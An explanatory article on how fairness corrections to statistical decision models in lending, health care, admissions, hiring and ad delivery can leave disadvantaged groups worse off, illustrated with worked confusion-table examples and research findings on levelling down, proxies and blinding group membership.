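# When a fairness correction to an algorithm makes group disparities worse

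## How gaps between groups are measured and corrected

Banks, courts, hospitals and welfare offices use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, who waits for trial in jail, who receives extra medical care and whose benefit claim is reviewed. These decisions often affect groups defined by race, sex, nationality or age unequally. A fairness correction is a change to the model intended to reduce that inequality, usually by helping the disadvantaged group, meaning the group that fares worse under the existing rule. Some corrections instead leave that group worse off, some widen the gap they were meant to narrow, and some shift the disadvantage to another group. How this happens depends on what the designers measure and which part of the model they change.

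### One rule, several gaps

Suppose a bank uses a model to turn each loan applicant's income, debts and payment history into a score from 0 to 100, where a higher score means repayment is more likely. The bank approves everyone who scores above 60. That cut-off is the threshold, and the score and threshold together make up the decision rule. With a higher threshold, the bank makes fewer bad loans but also refuses more people who would have repaid.

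In this invented example, 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a bank loan. A confusion table sorts them by whether the bank approved the loan and whether the applicant would have repaid it.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay (true positive) | 48 | 24 |
| Approved, would default (false positive) | 12 | 6 |
| Refused, would repay (false negative) | 12 | 16 |
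| Refused, would default (true negative) | 28 | 54 |

In group A, 60 of the 100 applicants would repay, and in group B, 40 would. These shares are the groups' base rates. A real bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can only estimate the bottom two rows. Five measures follow from the table.

| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | approved ÷ whole group | 60/100 = 60% | 30/100 = 30% |
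| True positive rate | approved repayers ÷ all repayers | 48/60 = 80% | 24/40 = 60% |
| False positive rate | approved defaulters ÷ all defaulters | 12/40 = 30% | 6/60 = 10% |
| False discovery rate | approved defaulters ÷ all approved | 12/60 = 20% | 6/30 = 20% |
| False positive share | approved defaulters ÷ whole group | 12/100 = 12% | 6/100 = 6% |

A gap is the difference between the two groups on one of these measures. Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, keep the sign when they subtract one group's rate from the other's, because the sign shows which group the rule favours. Here the gap in selection rates is 30 percentage points in favour of group A, while the gap in false discovery rates is zero. The bank could cite the zero gap to argue, correctly, that approved applicants from both groups are equally likely to be reliable. A critic could reply, also correctly,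 that a reliable applicant from group B faces a 40% chance of refusal, against 20% for one from group A.

When a rule flags people for a burden, such as a fraud investigation, a false positive is someone who is flagged despite having done nothing wrong. The false positive rate is the number of wrongly flagged people divided by the number of blameless people in the group, while the false positive share divides the same number by everyone in the group. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city chose the false positive share for its model because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly.

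### Demographic parity and equal opportunity

Two fairness requirements are common in this field. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates. The bank in the example fails this requirement, but could meet it by approving the same number of people in each group, whether 60, 30 or any other number. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, which means that among people who would repay, the same share in each group should get a loan.

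*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equal opportunity partly because of two problems with demographic parity. First, a bank could satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in group A and almost at random in group B, as long as it approved the same share of each group. Second, a bank with perfect foresight would violate demographic parity, because it would approve only the 60 applicants in group A and the 40 in group B who would repay. That bank would satisfy equal opportunity, with a true positive rate of 100% in both groups. The weakness of equal opportunity is that it relies on recorded outcomes, so any errors in the records about who is qualified carry over into the measure.

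It would be convenient to equalise everything at once, but an identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived from the confusion table rules this out. In the terms used here, with p for the base rate, it reads:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × false discovery rate/(1 − false discovery rate) × true positive rate

If two groups have the same false discovery rate and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, except in degenerate cases such as a rule that makes no mistakes.

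Chouldechova was writing about a dispute over COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The company behind COMPAS answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. In the Florida data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score with equally reliable ratings had to make at least one kind of error more often for one group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for the scores themselves in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. A score is calibrated if people with the same score have the same outcome rate in every group. Unless both groups reoffend at the same rate or prediction is perfect, a calibrated score must give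 different averages to the two groups' reoffenders, to their non-reoffenders, or to both.

The choice of measure should depend on the decision and the harm it can cause. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that only triggers a follow-up check, and equal false positive rates for detention, where each false positive means holding someone who would not have offended.

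### A case that called for correction

The best-known example of a model that disadvantaged a group comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. Places are expensive, so many health systems use commercial software to pick the patients. By industry estimates, such tools are used on roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

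In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues analysed one such tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify automatically. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

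The model did not use race. The problem was its label, the outcome it learned to predict. The developers wanted to find patients with great health needs, but they trained the model to predict medical spending, which insurers record in detail. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, for reasons that probably include poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. The score predicted spending about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who checked only that would have approved the model.

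The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same pattern. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the spending label with an index that combined spending and health, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%. This result comes from past records, not from patients selected using the new score. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the original findings concern one algorithm at one medical centre, but the manufacturer's national data weaken that objection.

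### Where a correction can be made

Developers train a model by fitting it to past cases with known labels. They can correct gaps between groups by changing the data before training, the training objective during it, or the model's output afterward.

Reweighting keeps every label in the training data but changes how much each record counts. It is more common than changing the label, the approach used in the health-care fix. *ABCinML* (2022) defines the weight for each combination of group and label as its expected frequency, if group and label were unrelated, divided by its observed frequency. Suppose the bank trains on 200 past loans with the same make-up as the applicants above. Half the borrowers belong to each group and half of all borrowers repaid, so each of the four combinations would contain 50 people if group and repayment were unrelated. In fact, 60 borrowers in group A repaid and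 40 defaulted, while in group B 40 repaid and 60 defaulted. Repayers in group B therefore get a weight of 50/40 = 1.25 and defaulters in group B a weight of 50/60, or about 0.83. In group A, repayers get 0.83 and defaulters 1.25.

The model now learns from data in which both groups appear to repay half the time. If the original labels understated how reliable group B is, this moves the model closer to the truth. If the difference in repayment was real, the model becomes too optimistic about group B and too pessimistic about group A. The formula works the same way in both cases, so the developer needs other evidence to determine which one applies.

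**The training objective.** Ordinary training searches for the model with the fewest or least costly errors. A developer can add a penalty for the gap, so that the search minimises

error + λ × size of the gap

where λ (lambda) sets the price of unfairness. The bank's present rule misjudges 46 of 200 applicants, or 23%, with a selection gap of 30 points. Imagine an alternative with 25% errors and a gap of 10 points. With λ at 0.05 the present rule wins, by 24.5 to 25.5. With λ at 0.2 the alternative wins, by 27 to 29. A constraint does much the same job with a hard limit: Yang and colleagues study the rule that makes errors as cheap as possible while the gap stays within a stated tolerance. There is also an adversarial version, which *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes, in which a second model tries to guess a person's group from the first model's predictions and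 the first model learns to make the guessing hard.

The simplest correction leaves the model as it is and adjusts its output by giving each group its own threshold. Suppose the bank keeps the threshold of 60 for group A but lowers it to 50 for group B, which adds 20 borrowers from group B, of whom 8 repay and 12 default. Group B's true positive rate rises to 32/40, or 80%, and its false positive rate to 18/60, or 30%. Both rates now match group A's, so the bank has gone beyond equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. But 18 of the 50 approved applicants in group B will default, a false discovery rate of 36% compared with 20% in group A, and the selection rates still differ, at 50% for group B and 60% for group A.

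Hardt and colleagues showed that two fixed thresholds, one for each group, are generally enough to equalise true positive rates, but that equalising false positive rates as well may require a lottery for applicants in some range of scores. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) adds that a score can stay calibrated in each group while group thresholds equalise the error rates of the decisions. The impossibility result for calibrated scores does not rule this out, because it concerns the scores themselves.

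Equalizing screening rates across groups can require very different risk thresholds. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) studied diabetes screening using US health survey data. They assumed that the benefits of a test outweigh its drawbacks for patients whose risk of diabetes is above 1.5%. By that standard, 76% of white patients and 93% of Asian patients should have a test. To screen the highest-risk 85% of every group instead, a clinic would have to lower the threshold to about 1% for white patients and raise it to about 2.5% for Asian patients.

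### Group-aware rules, group-blind rules and proxies

Separate thresholds are a group-aware rule, which a bank can use only if it knows each applicant's group when it decides and is allowed to act on it. A group-blind rule cannot use group membership at the moment of decision, a restriction the law often imposes in credit and employment. A developer can still correct for gaps during training by using group membership to compute the weights or the penalty, then release a model that does not take it as an input.

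Ignoring group membership also does not make a rule neutral, because other inputs, called proxies, carry information about the group. Suppose 80% of group B and 20% of group A live in the north of a city, and the model deducts 10 points for a northern address. Group B loses 8 points on average and group A loses 2, even though the model has no field for group. Hardt and colleagues call this redundant encoding. It is hard to remove because several harmless-looking inputs can together reveal a person's group even when none of them does so alone.

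Proxies for group membership also differ in whether they contain other relevant information. The language an applicant speaks at home may reveal their group but say nothing about their finances. Income may also differ between groups, but it directly affects whether someone can repay. Most people would object more to using the first than the second. Hardt and colleagues constructed one scenario of each kind, with exactly the same statistical relationship between the best available score, the groups and the outcomes in both. An auditor who sees only those three things cannot tell whether the score penalises people for their group or for their income.

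## What counts as a reversal

Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups apply to a bank for a loan. Under its old rule, the bank approves 300 applicants in the disadvantaged group and 500 in the other, a gap of 20 percentage points. Under a corrected rule, it approves 270 and 320, which narrows the gap to 5 points. The disadvantaged group now gets 30 fewer loans and the other group gets 180 fewer, yet the correction looks like a success if the gap is the only measure.

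A fairness correction produces a reversal when, compared with a baseline, it leaves the disadvantaged group worse off on the outcome that matters or widens the gap between groups on that outcome. The baseline can be a rule or a human process. Here it is the old rule, and the outcome that matters is getting a loan.

### The forms a reversal can take

The bank could have corrected its old rule, with its 300 and 500 approvals, in many other ways.

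| New approvals (disadvantaged group, other group) | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 270 and 320 | 5 points | Levelling down; both groups lose |
| 300 and 320 | 2 points | Levelling down; only the other group loses |
| 320 and 580 | 26 points | Wider gap |
| 450 and 400 | −5 points | Direction flip |
| 450 and 500 | 5 points | Narrower gap; the disadvantaged group gains |

Levelling down means that a gap narrows because one or both groups fare worse, while nobody in the disadvantaged group gains. A gap measure cannot detect this because it records only the difference between the groups, which is 50 whether they stand at 320 and 270 or at 500 and 450. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) blame levelling down on the habit of defining fairness only as a small gap, because lowering the better-treated group then counts as much as raising the other.

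Suppose that before the correction, a lender approves 300 loans for the disadvantaged group and 500 for the other group. A corrected rule that approves 320 and 580 gives the disadvantaged group 20 more loans but widens the gap from 200 to 260. This counts as a reversal because the correction was meant to narrow the gap, though someone who cares only about absolute numbers might not object. If the corrected rule instead approves 450 and 400, the gap changes sign, which is a direction flip. The disadvantaged group gains 150 loans, and the harm falls on the other group, which loses 100.

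In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) studied a common type of classifier whose designer sets an upper limit on the gap between groups. They proved that tightening this limit can reduce the number of favourable decisions in both groups at once.

Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta had to make the audience for each housing ad resemble, in race and gender, the users eligible to see it. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran 36 pairs of identical ads, with Meta's correction applied to one ad in each pair. In all 18 tests for race, the correction reduced the mismatch from above 10% to below 10%. But the corrected ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and in four of the six pairs for a hair-product ad, both groups being compared lost reach. The paired ads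 ran on separate audiences, so competition from other advertisers may explain part of any single difference.

Active harm and relative harm concern what happens to people after the decision. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) defines them for a bank whose loans change its customers' credit scores. Active harm means a group's average score falls. Relative harm means the group's average score ends up lower than it would have if the bank had chosen its lending rule without a fairness constraint.

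A second invented case shows both. A borrower who repays gains 75 points, one who defaults loses 150, and refused applicants keep their scores. *Not So Fair* (Jorgensen, Richert and colleagues, 2023) uses the same values, which it took from Liu and colleagues. The bank still approves 500 people in the advantaged group, and raises approvals in the disadvantaged group by lending to people who are less and less likely to repay.

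| Loans to the disadvantaged group | Approval gap | Repaid | Defaulted | Average score change across all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (old rule) | 20 points | 255 | 45 | +12.4 |
| 450 | 5 points | 315 | 135 | +3.4 |
| 500 | 0 points | 330 | 170 | −0.8 |

At 450 loans the correction causes relative harm, because the group is still better off than when it started but has gained less than it would have under the old rule. At 500 loans the approval gap is gone, but the average score has fallen, which is active harm. Both corrections would count as successes if judged by approvals alone.

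### Costs that are not reversals

Most corrections make an organisation less effective at its original goal, but this may not harm the disadvantaged group. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city with $10,000 to spend on rides to court for people who might otherwise miss a hearing. Black residents live farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. If the city maximises total appearances, it gets 730 extra appearances, and about 30% of rides go to Black residents. Giving them half the rides reduces the extra appearances to 710, so the programme is slightly less efficient, but the group it is meant to help receives more rides.

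Accuracy can also stay about the same while harm moves from one group to another. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) applied reweighting to simulated medical datasets. In one set-up, the smaller group made up 20% of patients and had an illness rate of 13.5%, against 10% in the larger group. Reweighting barely changed overall accuracy, but it raised the smaller group's rate of missed cases by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed patients per 10,000 members. Roughly three-quarters of the narrowing in the gap between the groups' miss rates came from this increase, and a quarter came from fewer misses in the larger group.

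Whether that result is a reversal depends on which group is disadvantaged. Before the correction, the model missed a smaller share of cases in the smaller group, so on that measure the correction harmed the group that had been better off. But the smaller group also had more illness, and a hospital that adopted reweighting to help it would have harmed it instead. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested automated corrections for software that flags college students for extra support, and found that some treat the smallest group as the deprived one. That worked for age and gender, where the smallest group also had the lowest rate of positive predictions, but failed for residency, where it did not.

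When only the advantaged group loses, as with 300 and 320 approvals, the correction is not a reversal, because the gap is smaller and the disadvantaged group is no worse off. The correction may still be wrong, and Mittelstadt and colleagues object to it because the loss benefits no one else.

When base rates differ, closing the gap on one fairness measure usually opens a gap on another, as Chouldechova's identity implies. In the earlier bank example, separate thresholds equalised the true positive rates but raised the share of bad loans in group B from 20% to 36%. That increase is a side effect if the only concern is whether reliable applicants get loans, but it may be a reversal if defaults ruin borrowers.

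### The baseline, the outcome and the time horizon

Whether 270 approvals count as a reversal depends on what they are compared with. The disadvantaged group has lost 30 approvals compared with the old model, which approved 300. If the bank had previously relied on loan officers who approved 250, the group has gained 20. In the credit-score case, active harm is measured against no lending at all, because refused applicants keep their scores. The rule with 450 loans does well by that standard, and only a comparison with the old rule shows the loss.

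Researchers and public bodies choose different baselines. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) requires that no group have a higher error under the corrected model than under the same model trained without a fairness constraint. A model could pass this test and still treat people worse than the staff it replaced. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, Amsterdam planned a broader test for its welfare fraud model. At the end of a pilot, the city would determine whether the new way of working was better for its citizens.

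The number of reversals should also be compared with how many occur by chance. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested several corrections on US census survey data. When a correction narrowed a gap by race or by sex, it made things worse for combined groups, such as women of one race, in 69.9% of cases. But the same pattern appeared 55% of the time between pairs of uncorrected models that differed only in their random seed, and therefore in the data sampled. Much of what looked like a reversal was ordinary variation between runs.

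Whether a correction counts as a reversal can depend entirely on which outcome is measured. *Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2019) gives an example, worked out here with 420 people per group. In the disadvantaged group, 140 people are certain to repay and 280 are certain to default. The bank can tell them apart, so it lends only to the 140. In the other group, 280 people have a 75% chance of repaying and 140 have a 25% chance. The bank lends to the 280, which reaches 210 of that group's 245 repayers, or six-sevenths.

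Now a regulator imposes equal opportunity. The disadvantaged group's true positive rate is already 100%, so the bank must either raise the other group's rate or lower this one. Lending to the riskiest applicants in the other group would be expensive, because a default costs the bank twice what a repaid loan earns. Refusing 20 reliable borrowers in the disadvantaged group costs much less, so the bank does that. The gap in true positive rates falls to zero, but the gap in approvals grows from 33 to 38 points. Judged by access to loans, the correction has hurt the group it was supposed to help.

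Whether a correction counts as a reversal can depend on when its effects are measured. A loan approval helps the borrower at first but hurts them later if they default. If they repay, their credit score can rise and make the next loan easier to get. Liu and colleagues look one step ahead because organisations periodically re-evaluate their systems, and because over longer periods the wider economy may matter more than the decisions. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) compares rules by the population each one produces after it has been in use. In its model, a correction can narrow a gap at launch and later overshoot, leaving the formerly disadvantaged group ahead, a change that an audit at launch would miss.

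### From a fairer-looking model to a better-off group

Jorgensen and colleagues describe a common assumption behind fairness corrections that the disadvantaged group should be better off with the correction than without it. Inferring that the group will be better off because the model looks fairer requires five premises.

1. What makes the model look fairer tracks the group's actual treatment.
2. The gap closes because the disadvantaged group's treatment improves.
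3. The data behind the measured gap resemble the people the model will meet.
4. A favourable decision benefits its recipient.
5. Applicants and officials go on behaving as before.

If a fairness metric does not track how people are treated, it may improve when their treatment has not. Meta's settlement counts impressions, the number of times an ad appears, rather than the number of people who see it. Imana and colleagues point out that showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfect equality between the sexes.

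A correctly measured gap may not show which group's outcomes changed. The bank measured its gap correctly, but approvals fell in both groups, from 300 to 270 in one and from 500 to 320 in the other. Tomar found the same problem with a method that sets separate thresholds to equalise error rates. The method lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both in the population as a whole and in the worst-served combined group. An auditor who required accuracy within one point of the uncorrected model's would have caught most of these cases, because only 1.7% of the method's apparent improvements met that standard.

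Even when a correction narrows a gap in testing, the gap can reappear or reverse once the model is in use if the test data are unrepresentative. Amsterdam revised its welfare model after tests revealed bias, but some biases, including one against women, remained in the live pilot, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Lending and hiring records are inherently unrepresentative because they contain outcomes only for people whom lenders or employers chose. Past discrimination can distort these records so much that a model trained on them favours the group that was discriminated against, which is known as bias reversal.

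Whether a favourable decision helps depends on what it leads to. Using 2003 credit data, Jorgensen and colleagues imposed demographic parity on a lending model and cut the gap in selection rates from 49.4 percentage points to 0.45. The disadvantaged group's credit scores fell on average because many of the added borrowers defaulted. The size of the harm depends on the assumed penalties for default. When a default lowered a borrower's score by as much as repayment raised it, demographic parity was the only one of five fairness constraints that still lowered the group's scores, although three of the others raised them less than the uncorrected model did. A favourable decision can also become less useful when too many people receive one. In *Fairness Theatre*, one correction would flag about half of all students for support. At a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, each adviser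 would have about 100 flagged students to contact in the first weeks of term.

Finally, people may react to the new rule. Meta's correction raised the cost of reaching a thousand people by 12% on average, and an advertiser who finds that too expensive can buy fewer ads. A loan officer who distrusts the new approvals might demand more paperwork from the group that received them. Either reaction would shrink or eliminate the benefit measured before the change.

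### The case for correcting anyway

Defenders of fairness corrections can reply that all five premises often hold, and that keeping an unfair rule also does harm. In the hospital case described earlier, keeping the spending-based score meant that Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to qualify automatically for extra care.

Theory supports the defender. Ben-Porat and colleagues proved that a correction cannot lower the disadvantaged group's welfare as long as the regulator's measure correctly identifies which group is worse off. In their model, a bank maximises profit and may treat the groups differently. Its profit from each group peaks at the level of lending it would choose freely, so it loses the least profit by equalising the groups somewhere between the two old levels. Starting from 300 and 500 approvals, such a bank would never drop below 300 in either group, and everyone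 in the disadvantaged group who would have received a loan still gets one. The guarantee assumes that the bank knows each applicant's true chance of repaying and that loans are on average worth having, so it does not cover failures of the third or fourth premise. It also does not cover a ban on using group membership, which Ben-Porat and colleagues show can hurt both groups.

Loans that a bank considers too risky may still be good for borrowers. Suppose the bank earns $1 on a repaid loan and loses $4 on a default, so it refuses anyone with less than an 80% chance of repaying. With the credit-score changes used above, a borrower's score rises on average whenever the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. An applicant with a 75% chance would gain an average of about 19 points from a loan (0.75 × 75 − 0.25 × 150) but is refused one. A moderate correction that gives such applicants loans helps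 them on average. Liu and colleagues showed that both demographic parity and equal opportunity can improve on the unconstrained rule in this way, depending partly on the relative sizes of the groups. If the bank also underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, corrections help in a wider range of cases.

Valdrighi and colleagues ask when a fairer rule would eventually be better for the lender too. They first consider a form of fairness that aims to help the worst-off group and never reduces anyone's approval rate. Suppose that disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point cost the lender less later, on average, if they get a loan than if they are refused. Then a lender that gives fairness little or no weight could switch to a fairer rule that is at least as good for both the lender and the worst-off group, and better for at least one of them. If the goal is instead to close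 the gap between groups, the lender's gains on the disadvantaged group must also outweigh its losses on the other group, and the correction must not overshoot.

A gain for the lender does not prove that borrowers are better off. A lender that judges its rule by accuracy can benefit when people default, because defaulting lowers their credit scores and makes them easier to classify correctly the next time they apply.

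## Removing group membership from the inputs

Deleting race or sex from a model's inputs is the simplest fairness correction. It can harm the group it is meant to protect, even though it looks neutral because two people who differ only in their group get the same score. If two groups with the same recorded inputs differ in their true risk, a group-blind model overestimates the risk of one and underestimates the risk of the other.

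### How a blind score averages over groups

Suppose a clinic scores 1,000 patients of the same age and weight. Of these, 900 belong to group A and have a 1% risk of diabetes, while 100 belong to group B and have a 2% risk. Without group membership, the model can give all of them only one score, the average:

score = 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 2% = 1.1%

The error for group B is group A's share of these patients times the difference in risk, 0.9 × (1% − 2%), or −0.9 percentage points. The error for group A is only +0.1 points. The smaller group gets the larger error because it has less weight in the average. If the clinic tests everyone with a score above 1.5%, it tests nobody and misses about two cases in group B. If group B instead made up 600 of the 1,000 patients, the score would be 1.6%, and the clinic would test everyone, including 400 people in group A who do not need it.

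Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found this pattern when they studied diabetes screening using health survey data on 18,000 US adults from 2011 to 2018. Their race-blind model used age and body-mass index (BMI). It gave a 30-year-old with a BMI of 21.5 a risk of about 1.15%, below the 1.5% at which a test is worthwhile, but the actual rate among Asian patients with that score was close to 2%. The model overestimated risk for white patients. It gave a 40-year-old with a BMI of 20.5 a risk of 1.9%, but the rate among similar white patients was 1.3%.

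A second model that included race and ethnicity avoided these errors. Measured against it, the blind model failed to recommend a test for nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit, and recommended one for about 9% of white patients for whom the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. Both groups did worse under the blind model, though the average loss per patient may be small, since a 2% risk is only slightly above the level at which testing becomes worthwhile.

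Whether averaging hurts the disadvantaged group depends partly on what a high score leads to. Underestimating a group's diabetes risk harms it because fewer of its members are offered a useful test, but underestimating its default risk gets it more loans because lenders refuse applicants with high scores. Deleting group membership therefore reduces a disadvantaged group's access to credit only if its members repay more reliably than their other inputs suggest.

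### How proxies fill the gap

When a model cannot use group membership, training shifts weight onto proxies for it. Suppose 100 nurses and 100 engineers apply for loans, and 80 of the nurses and 20 of the engineers are women. In both occupations, women repay 90% of the time and men 80%. The bank lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is above 85%.

| Applicants | True chance of repaying | Score without sex |
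|---|---|---|
| 80 women nurses | 90% | 88% |
| 20 men nurses | 80% | 88% |
| 20 women engineers | 90% | 82% |
| 80 men engineers | 80% | 82% |

With sex among its inputs, the model would approve all 100 women. Without it, the model gives nurses a higher score because most of them are women, so the bank approves 80 women and 20 men. The women engineers are denied loans because they work in a mostly male occupation. Deleting occupation as well would not help them, since all 200 applicants would then score 85%. Using occupation as a proxy for sex reduces the averaging error for women in jobs typical for women and increases it for women in unusual ones.

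A similar problem affects corrections that use group membership during training but not when the model makes decisions. Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova (2018), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, illustrated this with simulated hiring data containing only work experience and hair length. An ordinary model hired on experience alone and selected more men because they had more experience on average. The researchers then trained a model to hire men and women at nearly equal rates without using sex as an input. It did so by favouring long hair, so some long-haired men gained jobs and some short-haired women who would have been hired on experience lost them.

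The hiring gap narrowed, but the model still treated people differently by sex, and did so less accurately because it relied on a trait irrelevant to the job. Lipton and colleagues showed that separate thresholds for men and women generally narrow the gap by the same amount with less loss of accuracy. Separate thresholds also preserve the ranking within each group, so a woman with more experience never loses her place to a woman with less.

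### Evidence from admissions, lending and hiring

*Algorithmic Fairness* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) compares blind and group-aware models for college admission. The models were trained on a US survey that followed a national sample of students from eighth grade in 1988 into adulthood, and they predicted which students would earn a college grade average below 2.75. The researchers then simulated a college that admits the applicants with the best predictions. Whatever share of Black students the college wanted, fewer of the students admitted using the group-aware model fell below 2.75 than of those admitted using the blind model.

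The blind model did worse partly because it ranked Black applicants in the wrong order relative to one another. The same test score can predict different college results in different groups, for example if white students have had more coaching for the test, and a group-aware model can allow for that. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore argue that a college that values diversity should first predict results as accurately as possible, then express its preference by setting a different threshold for each group.

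This result has two limits. The survey recorded college grades only for people who went to college, so it cannot show how the others would have done. The recommended policy also uses race openly, which the US Supreme Court largely ruled out for college admissions in 2023.

Kelley, Ovchinnikov and Hardoon, in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, used a large public data set from a global online lender to simulate three kinds of law on the use of gender in lending. The first lets lenders collect applicants' gender and use it in the model. The second lets them collect it but not use it as an input to individual decisions, and the third bans collecting it. In a summary of the research, *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending*, Ovchinnikov (2022) reports that banning the use of gender led to significantly more discrimination and slightly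 lower profits.

Machine-learning models discriminated less than traditional statistical methods under all three kinds of law, so a lender could reduce discrimination by changing its modelling method, even where the law forbids using gender. The middle regime has an advantage over a complete ban, because a lender that holds gender data can at least measure the gap. Removing gender from the inputs would reduce women's access to loans where they repay more reliably than a model would predict from their other inputs. The study is a simulation on one lender's data, so it does not show how often this happens.

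US lenders already exclude race and gender from their models. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited a major US online lending platform and warn that such models can still inadvertently favour certain groups. An auditor has to compare predicted with actual repayment in each group to find out which groups a model favours, because the list of inputs alone doesn't show this.

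The best-known field experiment on blinding tested human recruiters. A 2006 French law required firms with more than 50 employees to use anonymous CVs, but the government never issued the regulations needed to enforce it (J-PAL research centre, *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes*). In 2009 the public employment service began offering anonymous CVs to firms that wanted them. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon randomly assigned participating firms to receive CVs with or without names (*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, 2015). The sample covered 598 job offers and 1,268 candidates in eight départements (J-PAL, *Discrimination à l'embauche et CV anonymes, en France*).

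Removing names from CVs reduced minority candidates' chances of being interviewed and hired. With names, about 1 in 10 minority candidates got an interview, compared with 1 in 8 other candidates. Without names, about 1 in 22 minority candidates got one, compared with 1 in 6 others. The gap grew from roughly 2.5 percentage points to 12.

Behaghel and colleagues give two explanations. First, firms chose whether to take part, and those that did may already have been well disposed towards minority candidates, in which case anonymity kept them from acting on it. Second, recruiters who knew a candidate's background may have made allowances for weak points on the CV. A year without work may be weaker evidence of low ability when the candidate faces discrimination in the job market, just as a test score may mean something different for a student who had no coaching.

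Because random assignment rules out most other explanations for the result, the experiment is strong evidence about voluntary schemes. It is much weaker evidence about a law that binds every firm, since the firms most likely to discriminate had little reason to volunteer. The government still abandoned the policy in 2015, after the results had caused considerable debate, according to J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France*. Hiding criminal records can also backfire, because employers who cannot see them may use race to guess who has one.

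### Causal definitions of fairness

Deleting race from an algorithm's inputs doesn't remove the indirect effects of race on the other inputs. If Black students have attended worse schools, race affects their test scores even when the college never sees their race. Some researchers therefore define fairness causally, by asking what would have happened if a decision, or a person's group, had been different. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) studies five such definitions, using college admission as its example.

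| Definition | What it requires of a college |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual predictive parity | Among rejected applicants, the same share of each group would have graduated if admitted |
| Counterfactual equalised odds | Among applicants who would graduate if admitted, each group has the same admission rate, and likewise among those who would not |
| Conditional principal fairness | Similar applicants, with the same prospects if admitted and if rejected, have the same admission rate in each group |
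| Counterfactual fairness | An applicant's chance of admission would be the same if the applicant's race had been different, including any effect of race on test scores |
| Path-specific fairness | As above, but only for effects of race through routes considered illegitimate, such as unequal access to test preparation |

The researchers simulated 100,000 applicants. One group had fewer educational opportunities, which lowered its average preparation and test scores. For each definition of fairness, they calculated the best admissions policy that met it, counting each expected graduate as 1 and adding 0.25 for each admitted student from the disadvantaged group. In every case, a policy with a separate threshold for each group filled the same number of places but admitted more students from the disadvantaged group and produced more graduates.

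Counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness produced the most extreme result, admission by lottery. Suppose the applicant with the best chance of admission has a 90% chance. Counterfactual fairness requires that the applicant would have had the same chance as a member of the other group. The applicant's score could then have been anything, so the requirement applies to the average chance across all possible scores in that group. Since nobody's chance is above 90%, the average can be 90% only if everyone in that group has a 90% chance. The same comparison in the opposite direction gives everyone in the first group a 90% chance too. All applicants must therefore have the same chance, so a college with places for a tenth of them would have to give each one a 10% chance of admission, regardless of preparation.

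This argument assumes that a change of race could lead to any test score. If the change instead moved every score by the same amount, say 20 points, the college could meet the requirement by setting the groups' thresholds 20 points apart. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider a uniform effect unlikely.

They also proved that the broader result holds beyond their simulation. For four of the five definitions, and for almost every possible population, any policy that satisfies the definition has an available alternative that every decision-maker they consider would prefer. For the fifth, counterfactual predictive parity, this is true in some common cases but not in general. The proof assumes that decision-makers agree on how to rank applicants within each group and differ only in how much they value diversity, so it does not refute someone who thinks that race should never affect an applicant's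 chances, whatever the consequences for graduation or diversity.

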